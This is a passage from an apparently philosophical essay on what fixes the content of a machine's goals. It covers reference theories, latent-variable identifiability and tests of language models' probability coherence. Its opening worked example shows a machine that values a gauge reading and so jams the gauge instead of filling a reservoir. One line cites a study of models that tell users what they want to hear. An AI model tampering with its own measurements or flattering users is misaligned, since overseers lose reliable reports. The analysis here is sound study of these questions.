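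The two sentences therefore have different roles, and machines with these two goals behave differently when they can tamper with the gauge. Suppose opening the valve gives a 0.95 chance of a full tank, and jamming the gauge leaves the chance at 0.5. A machine that assigns a utility of 1 to a full tank and 0 to anything else values opening the valve at 0.95 and jamming the gauge at 0.5, so it opens the valve. A machine that assigns 1 to a gauge reading of "full" and 0 to any other reading values opening the valve at 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.932 and jamming the gauge at 1, so it jams the gauge. P and the utility function are therefore enough to draw De Blanc's distinction between valuing the environment and valuing a reading, without a theory of reference.

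But this only works for errors that the machine can represent. If it cannot suppose that the gauge is wrong, then the two sentences have the same credence on every supposition and so share a role. Its credences would then leave open whether the goal concerns the tank or the gauge.

Even if a machine understands tampering, its credences may leave open whether "The tank is full" is about the water in the tank. Suppose a float rises with the water and pulls a cable that moves the needle. The machine can represent interference with the cable and the needle, but it has never considered that the float might stick. Its credences fit the hypothesis that "The tank is full" stands for the float's being at the top, since tampering with the cable breaks the needle's link to the float as well as its link to the water. If the machine acquires a sentence about the float, it can suppose that the float is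 stuck at the top of a dry tank. If its credence in a full tank drops on this supposition, the float is no longer a candidate. Each new kind of error that the machine can represent moves the best candidate one link further from the needle. Credences alone thus narrow the target substantially, though this assumes that "float" and "tampered" already refer to floats and tampering.

### Two streams

The discussion so far has assumed that the machine has a settled credence function. A machine that has to learn its world model faces a problem before its credences settle, because the same data may support several sets of latent variables.

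Suppose two streams feed the reservoir. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the flows of the north and south streams, measured from their averages in units that give each a variance of 1. They are independent and Gaussian, meaning that each follows a bell curve. One instrument reads their sum and another reads their difference:

$$x_1=z_1+z_2,\qquad x_2=z_1-z_2$$

Now rotate the two latent variables by 45 degrees:

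$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}$$

The probability density of two independent standard Gaussians depends only on $z_1^2+z_2^2$, which equals $u_1^2+u_2^2$. So $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent standard Gaussians. A machine that uses them can model the readings as $x_1=\sqrt2\,u_1$ and $x_2=-\sqrt2\,u_2$. It makes the same predictions as a machine that uses the streams, so no number of readings could favor one model over the other.

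The variables have quite different values, though, as *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) emphasizes for the general case. If the instruments read 3 and −1, then $z_1$ is 1 and $u_1$ is about 2.12. Suppose the designers give each machine the goal of keeping its first latent variable above 1.5. The machine that uses the streams has to act on the north stream, while the other machine's goal is already met. With a threshold of 0, exactly one of the two goals would be met on a quarter of all days.

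P distinguishes the two variables. Given readings of 3 and −1, one machine is certain that its first variable is above 1.5 and the other is certain that it isn't, so the variables have different roles. But the readings don't determine which credence function the machine will end up with, or which variable its designers will attach the goal to. Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee of translation doesn't help, because neither instrument alone reveals the flow of either stream.

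Fixing the units of the latents doesn't help either. *Identifiability of latent variable models with flexible latent distributions* (2026) points out that the latents can still be rotated after we standardize their means and covariances. *DSReg* (2026), a paper about learning world models, notes that a rotated model can be correct as a whole even though each of its variables mixes several of the real ones.

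Non-Gaussian distributions can help. If each stream's flow were equally likely to fall anywhere between two limits, a plot of $z_1$ against $z_2$ would fill a square, and a rotation would visibly tilt it. According to *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), if the latents are independent and non-Gaussian and the readings are linear mixtures of them, the data determine how they mix, except for the latents' order and scale. The result fails if two or more latents are Gaussian. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) proves a result for a wider class of models, again allowing at most one Gaussian latent.

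The exception about order also applies to the two tanks. A machine might discover that there are two streams and how much each contributes to every reading, but nothing in the data would determine which is "first". *Indeterminacy in Generative Models* (2022) explains that if the distribution of the latents is fixed, the changes that can't be detected from the data are exactly the maps from the latents onto themselves that preserve all their probabilities. Rotating two Gaussians is one such map. Exchanging L and R is another, since it only swaps two cases that each have a credence of 0.1.

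If the readings can depend nonlinearly on the latents, even non-Gaussian distributions don't solve the problem. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) gives the proof. We can replace each latent by its percentile, which is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and then replace the percentile by the corresponding value of a Gaussian. The latents are now independent Gaussians, whatever they were before, so we can rotate them and let the rest of the model undo the rotation. *DSReg* concludes that a learner needs some signal that changes when the latents rotate, and looks for it in how the observations depend on the estimated latents.

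### Causal links

The most obvious thing to add to P is the wiring. If a cable runs from the east tank to the part of the machine that sets its credence in L, then L is about the east tank. This settles the symmetrical case, and a causal link to the lake settles the surroundings in the same way.

Causal links are less useful for settling what the gauge leads the machine to represent, because the needle, the cable and the float all help cause its credence, and the needle is the closest cause. To choose among them, we need a reason to count one link in the chain as the thing represented. Teleological theories, one family of answers Chalmers describes, explain what a state represents by the function of the system it belongs to. Such functions usually come from evolution, but the reservoir machine never evolved, so its gauge presumably gets its function from the designers, who installed it to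 keep track of the water. This gives the right answer, but it makes the machine's target depend on what the designers wanted.

In the case of the two streams, a causal theory can explain why $u_1$ stands for the combined flow once a machine has learned to use $u_1$, but not why the machine should have learned that variable.

On the causal account, the reshuffled references fail because "East" can't denote the Eiffel Tower when the tower has no effect on the machine. Putnam replies that this is "just more theory". Once we accept the causal account, it becomes part of our total theory, and we can reinterpret the word "causes" along with everything else. If we interpret "causes" so that it applies to the tower whenever the tank does the causing, the sentence "'East' denotes what causes these readings" is true with "East" denoting the tower.

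Lewis answers, as Michael Devitt had before him, that Putnam misunderstands the constraint. It requires the referent to be the thing at the other end of the causal link, not that our *description* of the link come out true on some reading. The tower isn't at the other end, however we interpret the word "causes". This is easier to see with the small machine, because it has no sentences about cables. If an installer moves the cable to the west tank, L comes to depend on a different tank, though the sentences of the machine's theory stay the same.

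Putnam can still ask what fixes the reference of "cable" in that last sentence. Any answer will contain more words, and he can ask the same question about those. Lewis concedes that a skeptic who argues this way can't lose, but remarks that "truth is one thing, winning disputations another". A constraint could fix the reference of the words we use to describe it. Lewis also wonders why Putnam exempts philosophers who believe the mind grasps its objects by supernatural means, since "grasps" is as easy to reinterpret as "causes".

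Michael Resnick also found a gap in Putnam's argument. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Putnam needs every condition on an interpretation to correspond to something the theory can express. Tarski's work on truth provides a counterexample. We can require an interpretation to make every sentence of the theory true, but a consistent theory that includes elementary arithmetic can't define its own truth predicate, so it can't express that condition. The encyclopedia reports that most philosophers side with Lewis and Resnick, but it leaves open whether newer defenses of Putnam by Igor Douven, Barry Taylor and Tim Button succeed.

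Chalmers, in *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, generalizes this answer by distinguishing two kinds of constraint on reference. Some work because the thinker accepts a theory that includes them. Others work just because they hold, even if nobody believes them or has thought of them. Putnam puts constraints of the second kind into sentences, but that doesn't show that they work through those sentences.

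This seems enough to defeat the claim that nothing *could* fix reference, but it doesn't show that causal links fix it. Lewis himself thought that causal links matter mainly because our own descriptions mention them, as when we use "Gödel" for whoever is responsible for our having the name. If so, the causal constraint really is more theory, and something outside the theory has to fix reference.

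### Natural properties

Lewis proposes that naturalness helps determine what words refer to, an idea he adapts from G. H. Merrill. Most of the countless things and classes are miscellaneous, like the object made up of the coffee in Lewis's cup, the ink in a sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe. It is possible to refer to this object, but it is a worse candidate than a sparrow. The best candidates are the fundamental properties of physics, such as mass and charge. Cats and pencils rank lower because it takes a long chain of definitions to reach them from physics, but the chains for miscellaneous classes are far longer. The correct interpretation is the one that best balances the naturalness of the referents against how much of the speaker's theory comes out true.

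This rules out the reshuffled reading that brings in the Eiffel Tower. To define the reshuffled "is full", we have to start with ordinary fullness and add exceptions for one tank and one tower. The ordinary reading makes the same sentences true with simpler referents, so it is the better interpretation. (Lewis admits that some indeterminacy may remain. Quine's rival referents for a word for rabbits, such as undetached rabbit parts, seem to Lewis only slightly less natural than rabbits, if at all.) Naturalness also helps with the dry tank, because an interpretation that makes all the machine's opinions true will usually need very unnatural referents. It is better to let some of those opinions be false.

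Naturalness helps much less in the other cases. The east and west tanks are equally natural, and so are H2O and XYZ. A needle's position is at least as simple a physical property as a reservoir's being full, so naturalness might even favor the gauge. In the case of the two streams, $u_1$ is proportional to the total flow into the reservoir, which seems no less natural than the flow of the north stream alone.

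In *Eligibility and Inscrutability*, Williams (2005) defends Lewis's proposal against the charge that it is an ad hoc way to escape the argument, but also finds it severely limited as a remedy.

Chalmers raises a dilemma about when naturalness overrides what speakers would say. "Gold" refers to the element, not to a mixed class of gold and fool's gold. The element is certainly more natural, but speakers who know the facts also *judge* that fool's gold isn't gold. If naturalness could overrule such judgments, "Europe" might refer to a neat rectangle, and nearly everyone would be wrong about Europe's borders. If it never overrules them, then it seems to matter only through the speakers' own theory, which treats gold, but not Europe, as a natural kind.

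A version of this problem arises for the reservoir machine. Suppose its credences clearly show that it counts any liquid with the right density and conductivity as water. If naturalness took priority over these credences, the machine's goal would still require H2O. It is hard to accept that the machine could then know everything about the two liquids and still be mistaken about what satisfied its own goal. If its credences instead showed that it counted whatever kind of liquid is in the lake as water, they would already favor a natural kind, and naturalness would add nothing.

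Chalmers gives naturalness a smaller role, which is to break ties where a thinker has no judgment or an irrational one. For example, a person who adds badly and accepts "65 + 78 = 5" still means addition by "plus", rather than Kripke's "quus". This might be because addition is more natural than quus, or because of what the person ought to infer. A machine with a faulty adding circuit would be a similar case.

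Chalmers raises the same dilemma against causal theories. He suggests instead that inferential role fixes the basic concepts of logic and mathematics, and that direct acquaintance fixes others, such as color concepts. He suspects that acquaintance depends on consciousness. If so, a machine without experiences would need a substitute, and the function of its gauges is an obvious candidate. The machine's basic concepts would probably have to include causation as well as readings, because otherwise everything beyond the gauges could be reshuffled again.

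### What the machine does

Interpretivists, including Donald Davidson and Lewis in other work, choose the contents that make the best sense of how an agent acts. This is a natural approach to goals, because a goal is supposed to guide action. When the two-tank machine wants* L to be true, it sends a signal that opens the east tank's valve. This makes sense if L is about the east tank, but if L is about the west tank, the machine makes the same mistake every night.

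Action also rules out the interpretation on which the machine's words are about numbers, since on that interpretation no valve could affect whether its goal sentence was true. But action can't settle whether "East" refers to the east tank or the Eiffel Tower. "East is full" is true in the same possible worlds on both readings, so opening the valve is equally rational on both. Chalmers therefore thinks interpretation works better when perceptual representations already have fixed contents, and cites a 2020 book by Robbie Williams that combines interpretivism with the philosopher Karen Neander's teleological theory of perception.

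If the machine can easily jam the gauge but opens the valve instead, that is evidence that its goal concerns something beyond the reading. It doesn't show how far beyond, since the machine might still be willing to jam the float. A machine that never has the chance to tamper behaves the same way whichever goal it has. We also need to interpret choices with care because, in the Jeffrey–Bolker theory, more than one pair of credences and utilities can fit the same preferences.

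Action makes the most difference in the case of the two streams, provided the machine can act on one stream at a time. Suppose it closes a sluice that holds $z_1$ at −2. The two readings, which were independent before, now always add up to −4. A model that uses the streams can explain this as a change in one variable, while a model that uses $u_1$ and $u_2$ has to represent a single sluice as fixing a combination of both. This gives a machine that experiments a reason to prefer the streams as variables, which a machine that only watches lacks. If the machine could open and close only the pipe below the point where the streams meet, the total flow would be the better variable for the same reason.

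Action and causal links can also conflict, as they did when the installer connected the machine's gauge to the neighbor's reservoir.

| What remains open | Causal links | Naturalness | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surroundings: H2O or XYZ, this lake or another | close the gap | no help, since the candidates are equally natural | shows which reservoir the machine fills, but not which liquids would satisfy the goal |
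| Symmetry: east tank or west tank | close the gap | no help | closes the gap if each tank has its own valve |
| Permutation: tank or tower | close the gap if they work without being believed | closes most of the gap, on the same condition | excludes readings that make acting pointless, but not the tower |
| Sensor or world, where the credences don't settle it | need an account of the gauge's function | little help, and may favor the gauge | partial evidence, if the machine could tamper and doesn't |
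| Data: which latent variables to use | fix what a variable refers to only after the machine has learned it | little help | closes the gap if the machine can change one source at a time |

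## Whether learned systems have the credences the theory needs

The engineer could print out the reservoir machine's credence function only because the example supplied one. A trained neural network doesn't come with an explicit credence function. It consists of many numerical weights, which training adjusts to improve the outputs, and it may or may not contain anything that functions as Field's P.

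### A billion credences

Harman's figure of a billion conditional probabilities covers every combination of thirty reports the machine might receive. A thirty-first report would double the number.

A causal network needs to store only a hundred or so numbers, but calculating a credence from them also takes computation. If the variables are densely connected, the machine may have to go through most of the combinations of their values to calculate one credence exactly. P then contains credences that the machine's stored information determines but that it could never calculate.

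Block raises a dilemma similar to the one about the student who believes an axiom but doubts a theorem. The role a sentence would have for an ideal reasoner is very different from its role in any real agent's reasoning, but its actual role seems to include the agent's fallacies, such as the gambler's fallacy. Block doesn't resolve the dilemma.

The gambler's fallacy is one of the easier mistakes for Field to accommodate. A gambler who sees nine tails and then gives heads a credence of 0.7 breaks none of Popper's rules, which allow any credence in heads given nine tails. The gambler is incoherent only if they are also sure that the coin is fair and the tosses are independent. Otherwise, this odd expectation can be part of the role "heads" has for them. A credence of 0.7 in a sentence and 0.6 in its negation is harder for Field to accommodate. No function that obeys Popper's rules assigns both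 numbers, so there is no P in which the sentence could have a role.

### From sentences to vectors

Field also assumes that agents have inner sentences to assign credences to. A neural network's internal states are vectors (lists of numbers), which may not divide into words and sentences.

Chalmers allows contents that aren't sentence-like. His "generalized propositional attitudes" include a mouse's map-like representation of places, and he suggests that we could describe the content of such a state as a set of possible worlds. He also distinguishes currently active attitudes, which a network would encode in its activations, from standing ones, which it would encode in its weights. Most of P would have to be in the weights, because P covers suppositions the network may never process.

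Perhaps the theory could use credences in events, which are sets of possible states, instead of credences in sentences. Conditional credence works just as well for events, but Field's criterion becomes nearly trivial. Under this criterion, two sentences share a role if the agent is certain, on every normal supposition, that they have the same truth value. Two events meet this condition only if they are the same event, apart from cases the agent can't coherently suppose. The hard part is then deciding which event a given vector stands for.

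We also have to choose the states carefully. If they are possible worlds, and water is H2O in all of them, then the reservoir's being full of water and its being full of H2O are the same event, and we lose a distinction that Field's theory draws well. If they are states of the network's own model, including some in which its variables for water and H2O disagree, we keep the distinction. Events of this kind seem to be enough for comparing whole goals, but they have no parts, so they don't explain how a network could understand a new combination of familiar words.

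Chalmers proposes a practical version of the search, which he calls thought logging. The aim is a system that records an AI system's most relevant attitudes over time, including its credences and goals. He names several obstacles:

- Finding active concepts isn't enough. "Kill humans" and "Don't kill humans" involve the same ones.
- Researchers who look for attitudes inside AI systems have mostly looked for belief and knowledge, so they have paid little attention to goals.
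- "Belief" and "desire" are crude everyday terms, and explaining AI systems may require more precise ones.
- Degrees of desire have no obvious absolute scale, so utilities may only make sense relative to one another.

He regards this as a long-term project on which partial progress should be possible. A log of attitudes would also be incomplete in principle for Field's purposes, because it records only what a system thinks, and P includes what the system *would* think on any supposition. To find that out, an engineer would have to add the suppositions and rerun the system.

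### What a capable agent must have learned

There is a mathematical reason to expect something like P in capable agents. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that anyone who can observe how a sufficiently general agent pursues different goals can recover a predictive model of its environment. The proof applies to any architecture or training method, on these conditions:

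- The environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any of them to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change.
- The agent sees the state in full, has at least two actions and doesn't choose at random.
- The agent can pursue any goal made up of at most n steps in order, or a choice between such sequences. Its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

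To see how the proof works, suppose a pump starts with probability 0.7 each time the agent presses a button. We give the agent a goal it can meet in two ways. It can pull the left lever and then have the pump start at most k times in ten presses, or pull the right lever and then have it start more than k times. When k is 6, a perfect agent pulls the right lever, because the pump has a 65 percent chance of starting more than six times. When k is 7, it pulls the left lever, because the pump has a 62 percent chance of starting at most seven times. The agent switches levers at 7 out of 10, which reveals the probability of 0.7.

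For an imperfect agent, the error in the recovered probability is at most

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

If the true probability is 0.25 and n is 101, the recovered probability is within about 0.06 of the truth when δ is 0, and within about 0.09 when δ is 0.5. But if the true probability is 0.001, the error bound even for a perfect agent is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself. So a very capable agent may still have learned nothing about a rare event such as a dam bursting.

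Richens and colleagues also tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a small artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered the probabilities with a low average error, although the agents failed completely at some goals.

The method avoids the earlier problem of rival credences and utilities, because the experimenter sets the agent's goals and so knows them. But it recovers the environment's real probabilities, whereas Field's P consists of the agent's own. Richens and colleagues point out that the method would recover the agent's own model if we assumed instead that the agent does nearly as well as possible by the standards of that model. This version would suit Field better, but it assumes that the agent has such a model.

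A transition model also contains much less than P. It gives the probability that the reservoir will be full tomorrow if it is half full today and the valve is open, but no credence that the reservoir is half full today. It need not determine which of two things that change together causes the other. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows. It doesn't apply to agents whose goals each have to be met in one step, and Richens and colleagues prove that the behavior of such an agent need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. The reservoir machine, as first described, makes a single choice each night and could be an agent of this kind.

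Latent variables are a more serious gap, because "water" is one. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of the state, as long as δ is below one half. But the proof uses goals about the hidden states, and an agent can meet these goals by moving at random after its first action, without finding out that it has succeeded. Cifuentes notes that if the goals concern observations instead, an agent can be optimal without knowing the hidden states. So the theorem doesn't explain how a latent variable gets into an agent's goals.

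### Three candidates for a language model's credence

Researchers have tested the probabilities of language models more directly than those of any other learned system. If we ask a language model whether the reservoir is full, at least three numbers might be its credence.

| Candidate | How to obtain it | What it might reflect instead |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token probability | Read off how probable the model makes "yes" as its next word | How texts of this kind usually continue |
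| Stated probability | Ask the model for a number | A habit of speech, or a sum done for the occasion |
| Internal readout | Train a small program, called a probe, to turn the model's activations into a probability | Something the probe has learned that the model doesn't use |

Many researchers avoid choosing between these. *BASIL* (2025), a study of models that tell users what they want to hear, uses "beliefs" for the probabilities a model gives when prompted, without assuming that they match its internal states. This is sensible for measuring behavior, but a theory of a goal's internal side requires knowing which numbers guide the system.

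Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, obtained two of these numbers, next-token probabilities and stated probabilities, from one model, Qwen3.8-27B, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. They used 160 items, each with three possible labels, and told the model that exactly one label applied. They then asked whether the label was X and, separately, whether it was not X. The probabilities for the two questions should have added up to 1, but the average absolute error was 0.293 for next-token probabilities and 0.122 for stated ones. On average, the next-token sums were 0.264 too low and the stated sums 0.054 too high, so the two kinds of probability can't both be the model's credences.

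Field's later theory of vagueness allows credences in a sentence and its negation to add up to less than 1. The next-token probabilities fit this theory in one respect, because on the 100 language-inference items they violated the sum-to-1 rule more where human labelers disagreed more. But the sums were also far from 1 where the model was confident, and the theory doesn't account for stated probabilities that add up to more than 1.

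One of their checks comes close to testing Field's criterion directly. If exactly one of the labels X, Y and Z applies, "The label is not X" and "The label is Y or Z" should have the same credence. The model's next-token probabilities for the two differed by 0.106 on average. For Jev, a commercial model built to answer questions with probabilities, the difference was 0.060.

Next-token probabilities do carry some information about evidence. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) tested models with up to about 15 billion parameters, trained only to predict text. They measured, for example, how a remark about liking social observers changed the odds that "My favourite author is" would continue with "Jane Austen" instead of "William Shakespeare". They then compared each change with the one Bayes' rule required, given the model's own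 probabilities for the remark. The correlation between the two was 0.48 for the smallest model and 0.74 for the largest. But all the models updated too little. For each additional unit of required change in the log odds, the actual change increased by less than 0.5.

These are credences about how a text will continue. They might also be credences about the world if the model treats the text as an honest report, but the sentence about a favorite author is about an imaginary speaker. Imran and colleagues say it is unclear whether such probabilities match the beliefs that guide action.

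### Stated probabilities in current models

Stated probabilities are more plausibly about the world, because we can ask a system about the world directly. Early results were discouraging. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Zhu and Griffiths found that GPT-4's stated probabilities systematically violated the rules of probability, in much the same way as people's do.

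Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven current models on the law of total probability, which follows from Popper's rules and matters especially for latent variables. Suppose a model gives rain a credence of 0.25, and gives a full reservoir 0.9 if it rains and 0.5 if it doesn't. Its credence in a full reservoir should then be 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.6. The models had to infer a hidden fact, such as whether a news source was careful, from records, and each question went into a separate conversation. The table gives the gaps between the direct and calculated answers in log-odds, a scale on which 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near a credence of one half.

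| Model | Average gap | Part that persisted when Potash reworded the questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The last column is a root-mean-square over a smaller set of questions, so it can exceed the average. The two most coherent models were off by less than 2 percentage points on average. GLM and Gemini had the same average gap. Most of GLM's was noise, so asking several times and averaging the answers would reduce it, but Gemini's answers conflicted however Potash phrased the questions.

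All seven models did well when the prompt contained every number, and had more trouble when they had to turn words like "usually" into probabilities or combine several claims. So some of the agreement may come from doing the same calculation each time. The results can still be credences, because an agent has to calculate most of P when it needs it, and Field cares about whether different ways of calculating a probability give the same number.

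Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found much more conflict between separate conversations. They asked three older models about future events and looked for Dutch Books, sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. If a model gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to its only alternative, for example, someone can sell it bets on both for a total of 1.10, and the bets will pay back exactly 1. When each question had its own conversation, more than half the scenarios allowed a Dutch Book in almost every test. When all related questions were in one conversation, the rate fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

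Potash's test used newer models than Filbry and colleagues' test and gave them the same records in every conversation, whereas Filbry and colleagues' models had to rely on what they had learned in training. Within one conversation, a model can also see its earlier answers and make later ones consistent with them, which may create coherent credences rather than reveal ones it already had.

### Learning from evidence

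A model whose credences are coherent at one moment may still not learn as a Bayesian would. Filbry and colleagues tested this with games of Twenty Questions and with invented worlds in which a model had to identify a protein from experiments. In the protein worlds, they gave the model its starting credences and all the relevant probabilities. Without step-by-step reasoning, every model fell well behind a Bayesian program, which by the end gave the right answer a probability more than 30 percentage points higher than the models did.

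With reasoning switched on, newer models gave almost exactly the right credences in the simpler protein worlds. Gemma 4 31B also stayed mostly consistent with its own judgments for up to ten questions about animals. The animal result is more relevant to Field because the model had to supply the probabilities itself.

In the harder protein worlds, no formula gives the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the need for a simulation, but it couldn't run one, so it sometimes made up the results. When the researchers let it write and run code, it matched the Bayesian program. This is the earlier worry about how much calculation a real system would need. The evidence and the starting credences determined a number, but whether the model had that number as its credence depended on its tools.

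Another test checks whether a learner expects its credence to change on average. The reservoir machine gives rain a credence of 0.25. It gives a probability of 0.3 to the barometer falling, which would raise its credence in rain to 0.75. Otherwise, that credence would drop to about 0.036. The weighted average, 0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.036, is again 0.25. A Bayesian agent never expects its credence to drift in a particular direction. According to *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Falck and colleagues showed in 2024 that the language models of the time broke a version of this condition.

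### Looking inside

Some evidence suggests that models contain better credences than the ones they state. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that, in early rounds of games, internal readouts followed Bayes' rule much more closely than stated beliefs did. *Recovering Event Probabilities from Large Language Model Embeddings via Axiomatic Constraints* (2025) describes how to extract coherent probabilities from a model's internal vectors by requiring the result to obey the probability axioms.

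If the method imposes coherence, finding it is weak evidence that the model is coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, expect many internal structures to be approximately coherent, so they think coherence alone can't identify a model's beliefs. They propose that a representation of belief should also be accurate, work the same way across different subjects, and be used by the model.

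For goals, the most important standard is whether the machine uses the representation to make choices. An engineer could test this by changing the representation and seeing whether the machine's choices change as they should. If raising the internal number for rain makes the machine keep its valve shut, that number is a much better candidate for its credence than one that is only useful for predicting what the machine will say.

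Field's theory needs credences that guide the agent and are also coherent, and an agent can meet the first condition without the second. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), which tests whether models' stated beliefs match their decisions, points out that a decision maker can truly hold beliefs that don't form a valid probability distribution.

### How much coherence a role needs

Field's criterion needs less coherence than his theory does. We can ask whether two sentences have the same number on every supposition even if the numbers break the rules of probability. But the criterion would then be much less useful, because a sentence might not share a role with its double negation, and the roles of A and B might not determine the role of "A and B". If the numbers also change whenever someone rewords a question, a sentence might not even share a role with itself.

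One remedy is to replace the agent's numbers with the nearest coherent ones, which also suggests an answer to Block's dilemma. For one of the labels in Li and colleagues' experiment, the next-token probabilities averaged 0.11 for the statement and 0.42 for its negation. To make them sum to 1, we could scale both up in proportion, which gives the statement 0.21, or add the same amount to each, which gives it 0.345. Nothing in the model shows which of these is its ideal credence. But if the numbers had been 0.6 and 0.415, both methods would have given about 0.59. When an agent is nearly coherent, its ideal and actual roles are nearly the same, so it matters little which one Field chooses.

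How close to consistent the credences must be depends on the decision. With the original utilities, the reservoir machine should open its valve whenever its credence in rain is below 0.625. If its credence is around 0.25, an inconsistency of 2 percentage points doesn't change what it does. If its credence is around 0.62, the same inconsistency could make it open the valve when we phrase the question one way and keep it shut when we phrase it another.

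A fragmented system is harder to repair, because the average of its parts' credences may not describe any of the parts. Suppose the part that controls the valve has a credence of 0.25 in rain, and the part that answers questions has a credence of 0.7. The machine opens the valve while reporting a credence at which it should have kept the valve shut. It seems best to say that "The reservoir is full of water" has a role in each part, and that the internal side of the machine's goal is the sentence's role in the part that controls the valve. If both parts control valves, the machine may have two goals that the same sentence happens to express.

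For an agent built from a language model, the part that acts may be the model within a single conversation, with its own evidence and record of earlier answers. The results on stated probabilities make it plausible that a current model, given time to reason, can have something close to a Field role within one conversation. There is less reason to attribute a single role to the model across all its conversations. Two copies with the same weights and written goal could then reason about the goal differently enough that its internal side differed somewhat between them.
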